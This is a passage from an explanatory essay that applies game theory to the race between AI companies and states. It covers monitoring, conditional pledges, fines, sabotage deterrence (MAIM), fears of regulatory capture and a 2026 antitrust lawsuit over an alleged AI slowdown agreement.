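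Inspectors would have even more trouble working out what a system is for, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Nuclear weapons programmes have distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so a state that wanted to monitor a rival's military AI would need access to the rival's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

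One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and to markets that exclude non-members. Such markers would help states see what their rivals were deploying, but would not reveal a reckless training run inside a civilian company.

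The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2026 could fill part of that gap, since they would see systems before release. But they would not let the American or Chinese government see inside the other country's laboratories.

The kind of information companies disclose matters as well as the amount. Evidence that a company has delayed a training run or kept to a limit gives rivals more confidence that it will be careful than figures on model performance do, since those may only show how close the race is. Joint public warnings about danger can also build more confidence than private briefings.

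*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, because monitoring calms a race only until a rival is close to deploying. A laggard that sees it is about to lose has less reason to rush if it is guaranteed a share of the prize. Monitoring is also necessary for liability, because a rival can be made to forfeit a deposit for lacking a safety certificate only if someone can tell whether its system has one.

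### Going first

A player can reduce some of the uncertainty by choosing before its rival. When the damage is twice the prize, two reckless players get 0 each and two careful ones get 50 each. If one player commits to caution and the other sees this, the second gets 14 more by being careful than by being reckless. The first player gets −26 if the second is reckless, so it should go first only if it thinks the second is at least 34 per cent likely to follow. If they chose at the same time, it would have to think the other was at least 65 per cent likely to be careful.

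Committing to caution first selects the careful equilibrium where one already exists, but only if the commitment is visible and lasting. It doesn't change either player's payoffs, so it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the second player would take advantage of the first player's caution.

Slowing down first is less risky for a leader than for a laggard, because the leader may still be ahead if nobody follows. But the laggard may not follow, since it can use the pause to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, catching up does no harm as long as the laggard then slows down too. A company that plans to slow down first should therefore say how much of its lead it is prepared to lose.

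### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge removes the risk of being careful alone. Each player promises to be careful if the others make the same promise, and none is bound until they do, so a player who signs loses nothing if the others refuse. But the pledge must be binding once it takes effect, or it is only cheap talk.

With more than two players, a pledge has to specify how many must sign before it takes effect. Treaties often do this with a *minimum-participation clause*. The economist Scott Barrett has studied how these clauses work in environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

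Suppose the players in the race with five rivals can sign an agreement to be careful, which takes effect once enough of them have signed. This race shows how the number of signatures required matters. When the damage is ten times the prize, each player expects 20 if all are careful and −184 if all are reckless, while a player that is careful alone expects −192.

| Signatures required | Payoff to each signatory if the others stay reckless | Best choice for those who haven't signed |
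|---|---|---|
| 2 | −183 | Reckless, if they expect each other to be |
| 3 | −167 | Careful |
| 4 | −131 | Careful |
| 5 | 20 | Everyone has signed |

A requirement of three signatures is the most useful here, because three players form the smallest critical coalition at this level of damage, and their caution is enough to make the other two cautious as well. If one player insists on being reckless, the other four can still get −131 each instead of −184. A requirement of five signatures would let that player block the agreement.

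Even after three players sign, the agreement needs monitoring until the last two follow, because a signatory could still gain a little by secretly turning reckless.

The same clause is much weaker in a prisoner's dilemma. If the damage only equals the prize, four careful players facing one reckless rival get about −6 each, while the rival gets about 42. The careful players would do better if all five were reckless, since each would then get −4. Only a unanimous agreement is worth signing, and each signatory would then gain by breaking it.

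High participation requirements can also prevent a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and has never come into force. Bova and colleagues suggest an equally strict rule for a windfall clause, under which nobody has to pay unless every competitor has signed. The rule protects those who sign but gives each competitor a veto.

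A treaty can also penalize countries that don't join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and Barrett has argued that this made joining more attractive as membership grew. An AI treaty's members might refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members. Such a rule would change the payoffs as well as reassure members, but it works only if members control something that non-members need.

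### Rules backed by penalties

Regulation can change the game rivals are playing, depending on the size of the penalty. Suppose the damage equals the prize and a regulator fines every reckless player. A fine between 4 and 28 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both stable. A fine above 28 makes caution the best choice whatever the rival does.

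A modest fine may do little if each company still expects the others to be reckless. It could work better alongside a public agreement or a well-known starting date, which would give companies a reason to change course together. The fine might not have to be permanent, since groups in Brandts and Cooper's experiment kept cooperating after a higher bonus ended.

In June 2026 Amodei called for a much stronger rule. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted frontier models to undergo rigorous tests and audits, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed. If the rule worked, a reckless company could no longer win the market by releasing first. But it might still train a dangerous model and use it internally, and a foreign rival could ignore the rule.

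No government can regulate its rivals. States can make agreements with penalties, but *Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete proposals for enforcing such an agreement on a major power. The usual suggestion is severe economic sanctions, which might not deter a country that expected to become immune to them by winning the race.

### The threat of sabotage

States could instead threaten to wreck each other's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which rivals preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods range from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

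In the worked example, such a threat reduces the speed advantage. Suppose the damage equals the prize, and a careful player tries to sabotage any rival that races ahead. Successful sabotage brings the two back to even odds. Mutual caution becomes stable if sabotage succeeds more than 17 per cent of the time. Above 58 per cent, caution is the better choice even against a reckless rival, so mutual recklessness is no longer stable and the game is no longer a stag hunt.

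The calculation leaves out retaliation, and sabotage can itself become the reckless choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round each side's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control.

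Hendrycks et al. and Root disagree about what sabotage does. In MAIM, the threat of sabotage deters racing, so sabotage should rarely happen, whereas in Root's basic model both sides carry it out and end up worse off. Which is more realistic depends on whether states can reserve sabotage for a dangerous bid for dominance, and whether a rival that stays within the limits can trust that it won't be sabotaged.

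*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. A covert attack may also leave its victim unsure whom to punish, as Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He lists reassurance and rewards, such as sharing technology, as another way to discourage attacks.

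*Against racing to AGI* is also undecided about MAIM. Deterrence could buy time, but better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without the large data centres that rivals can attack. If frontier projects also learned to resist hackers, missiles might be the only way left to threaten them. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden project was inside.

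The paper adds that leaders must already believe in MAIM for it to work. Each side has to expect the other to see advanced AI as dangerous enough to justify an attack. A government that doesn't share this expectation may keep building until it is attacked. Deterrence therefore still has the problem of expectations unless the threat is obvious and reliable.

### Is the temptation too great?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. Because a lead of months might be decisive, each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. He thought that anyone who took the danger seriously enough to want a treaty would also see how much they could gain by breaking it.

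The temptation to break out can make mutual caution unstable, while the fear that others will break out matters even if caution is stable. In the worked example, suppose a player that breaks the agreement is certain to win. Mutual caution is still stable once the damage exceeds 1.5 times the prize, because breaking out still carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. But when the damage is five times the prize, the certainty of winning raises the critical belief from 23 to 36 per cent. An agreement is therefore still possible if the danger is great enough, but the players need to trust each other more.

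*Against racing to AGI* also gives reasons to doubt that the winner's prize would be so large. The leading companies' security is probably not good enough to stop a powerful state from stealing a model, so a lead might not last. A very fast breakout would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that racing would give rivals a reason to start a war before anyone won the race.

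Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue their case in *Against racing to AGI* with a series of payoff tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Because they have doubts about the prize, they reduce the value of racing alone to 3, which removes the temptation to cheat. They then raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation and deterrence can reduce the other dangers, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

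According to the paper, only the order of these numbers matters. The last step is open to question because it counts benefits that restraint would bring only if rivals cooperated well. A sceptic who thinks cooperation would be shallow and full of cheating would not raise the 3 to a 5. But the sceptic can't simply assume that the rival will race, because, as the paper points out, one side's racing can convince the other that it has to race too.

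Another objection is that slowing down may not make AI much safer. Researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, in which case delaying the models also delays the safety research. The worked example assumes that a careful winner never causes a catastrophe. If caution only halved the danger, from 20 to 10 per cent, mutual caution would require damage of 3 times the prize instead of 1.22 times, and caution would become risk-dominant at 5.8 times instead of 2.6. A proposal to slow down is therefore much stronger if it specifies what researchers will do with the extra time.

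Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster, more open race could shorten the most dangerous period, the one before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already leads developers to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. But rivals can be more open without moving faster, and if they could see each other's progress clearly, Kreps's reason to hurry would be much weaker.

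### Who benefits from a pause?

A slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that safety rules could shut out competitors, much as an expensive approval process can keep cheap generic drugs off the market. It raises particular concern about restrictions on open-source models, which compete with those of Anthropic and other large companies.

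Some officials share this suspicion. In September 2026, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and exemptions from antitrust law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view more bluntly.

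Amodei has answered that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reported in August. A rule's design can help test this claim. Limits that apply only to the most capable systems would let smaller firms catch up, whereas licences and fixed costs for every firm would keep smaller firms out.

The suspicion has some basis in the theory, because profits from reduced competition can make an agreement stable. When the damage equals the prize, a careful player with a careful rival gets 50 and could get 54 by turning reckless. If the slowdown also let each company charge its customers an extra 10, each would get 60 from mutual caution and neither would gain by turning reckless. The companies would be safer and richer, but their customers would pay more. A regulator therefore can't conclude from the companies' support that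 an agreement is mainly about safety.

### The antitrust problem

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers want an injunction and triple damages.

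The plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked documents, treating Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint cites Amodei's remark that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. It cites Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. The day after Altman's reply, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

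According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs complain that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. But in a stag hunt, a company needs to hear from its rivals before it can safely slow down. Their public statements might reassure it, but the plaintiffs cite those same statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

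These are allegations, and a court may decide that endorsing a slower pace is not an agreement to adopt one. But the risk of triple damages still makes it less attractive for companies to be careful together. They may respond by saying less to each other, which would make coordination harder even if they eventually won the case.

Congress could remove the antitrust risk. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time of the suit. An exemption limited to safety tests, verification and the pace of the most dangerous research would address some of the objections, especially if it excluded prices and product plans and let regulators attend the discussions.

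Companies also have options that don't depend on an exemption. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A company can also slow down first, publish evidence that it has done so, and let its rivals decide independently whether to follow. This is riskier than a joint agreement, but in a stag hunt it may be enough to move rivals to the careful outcome.
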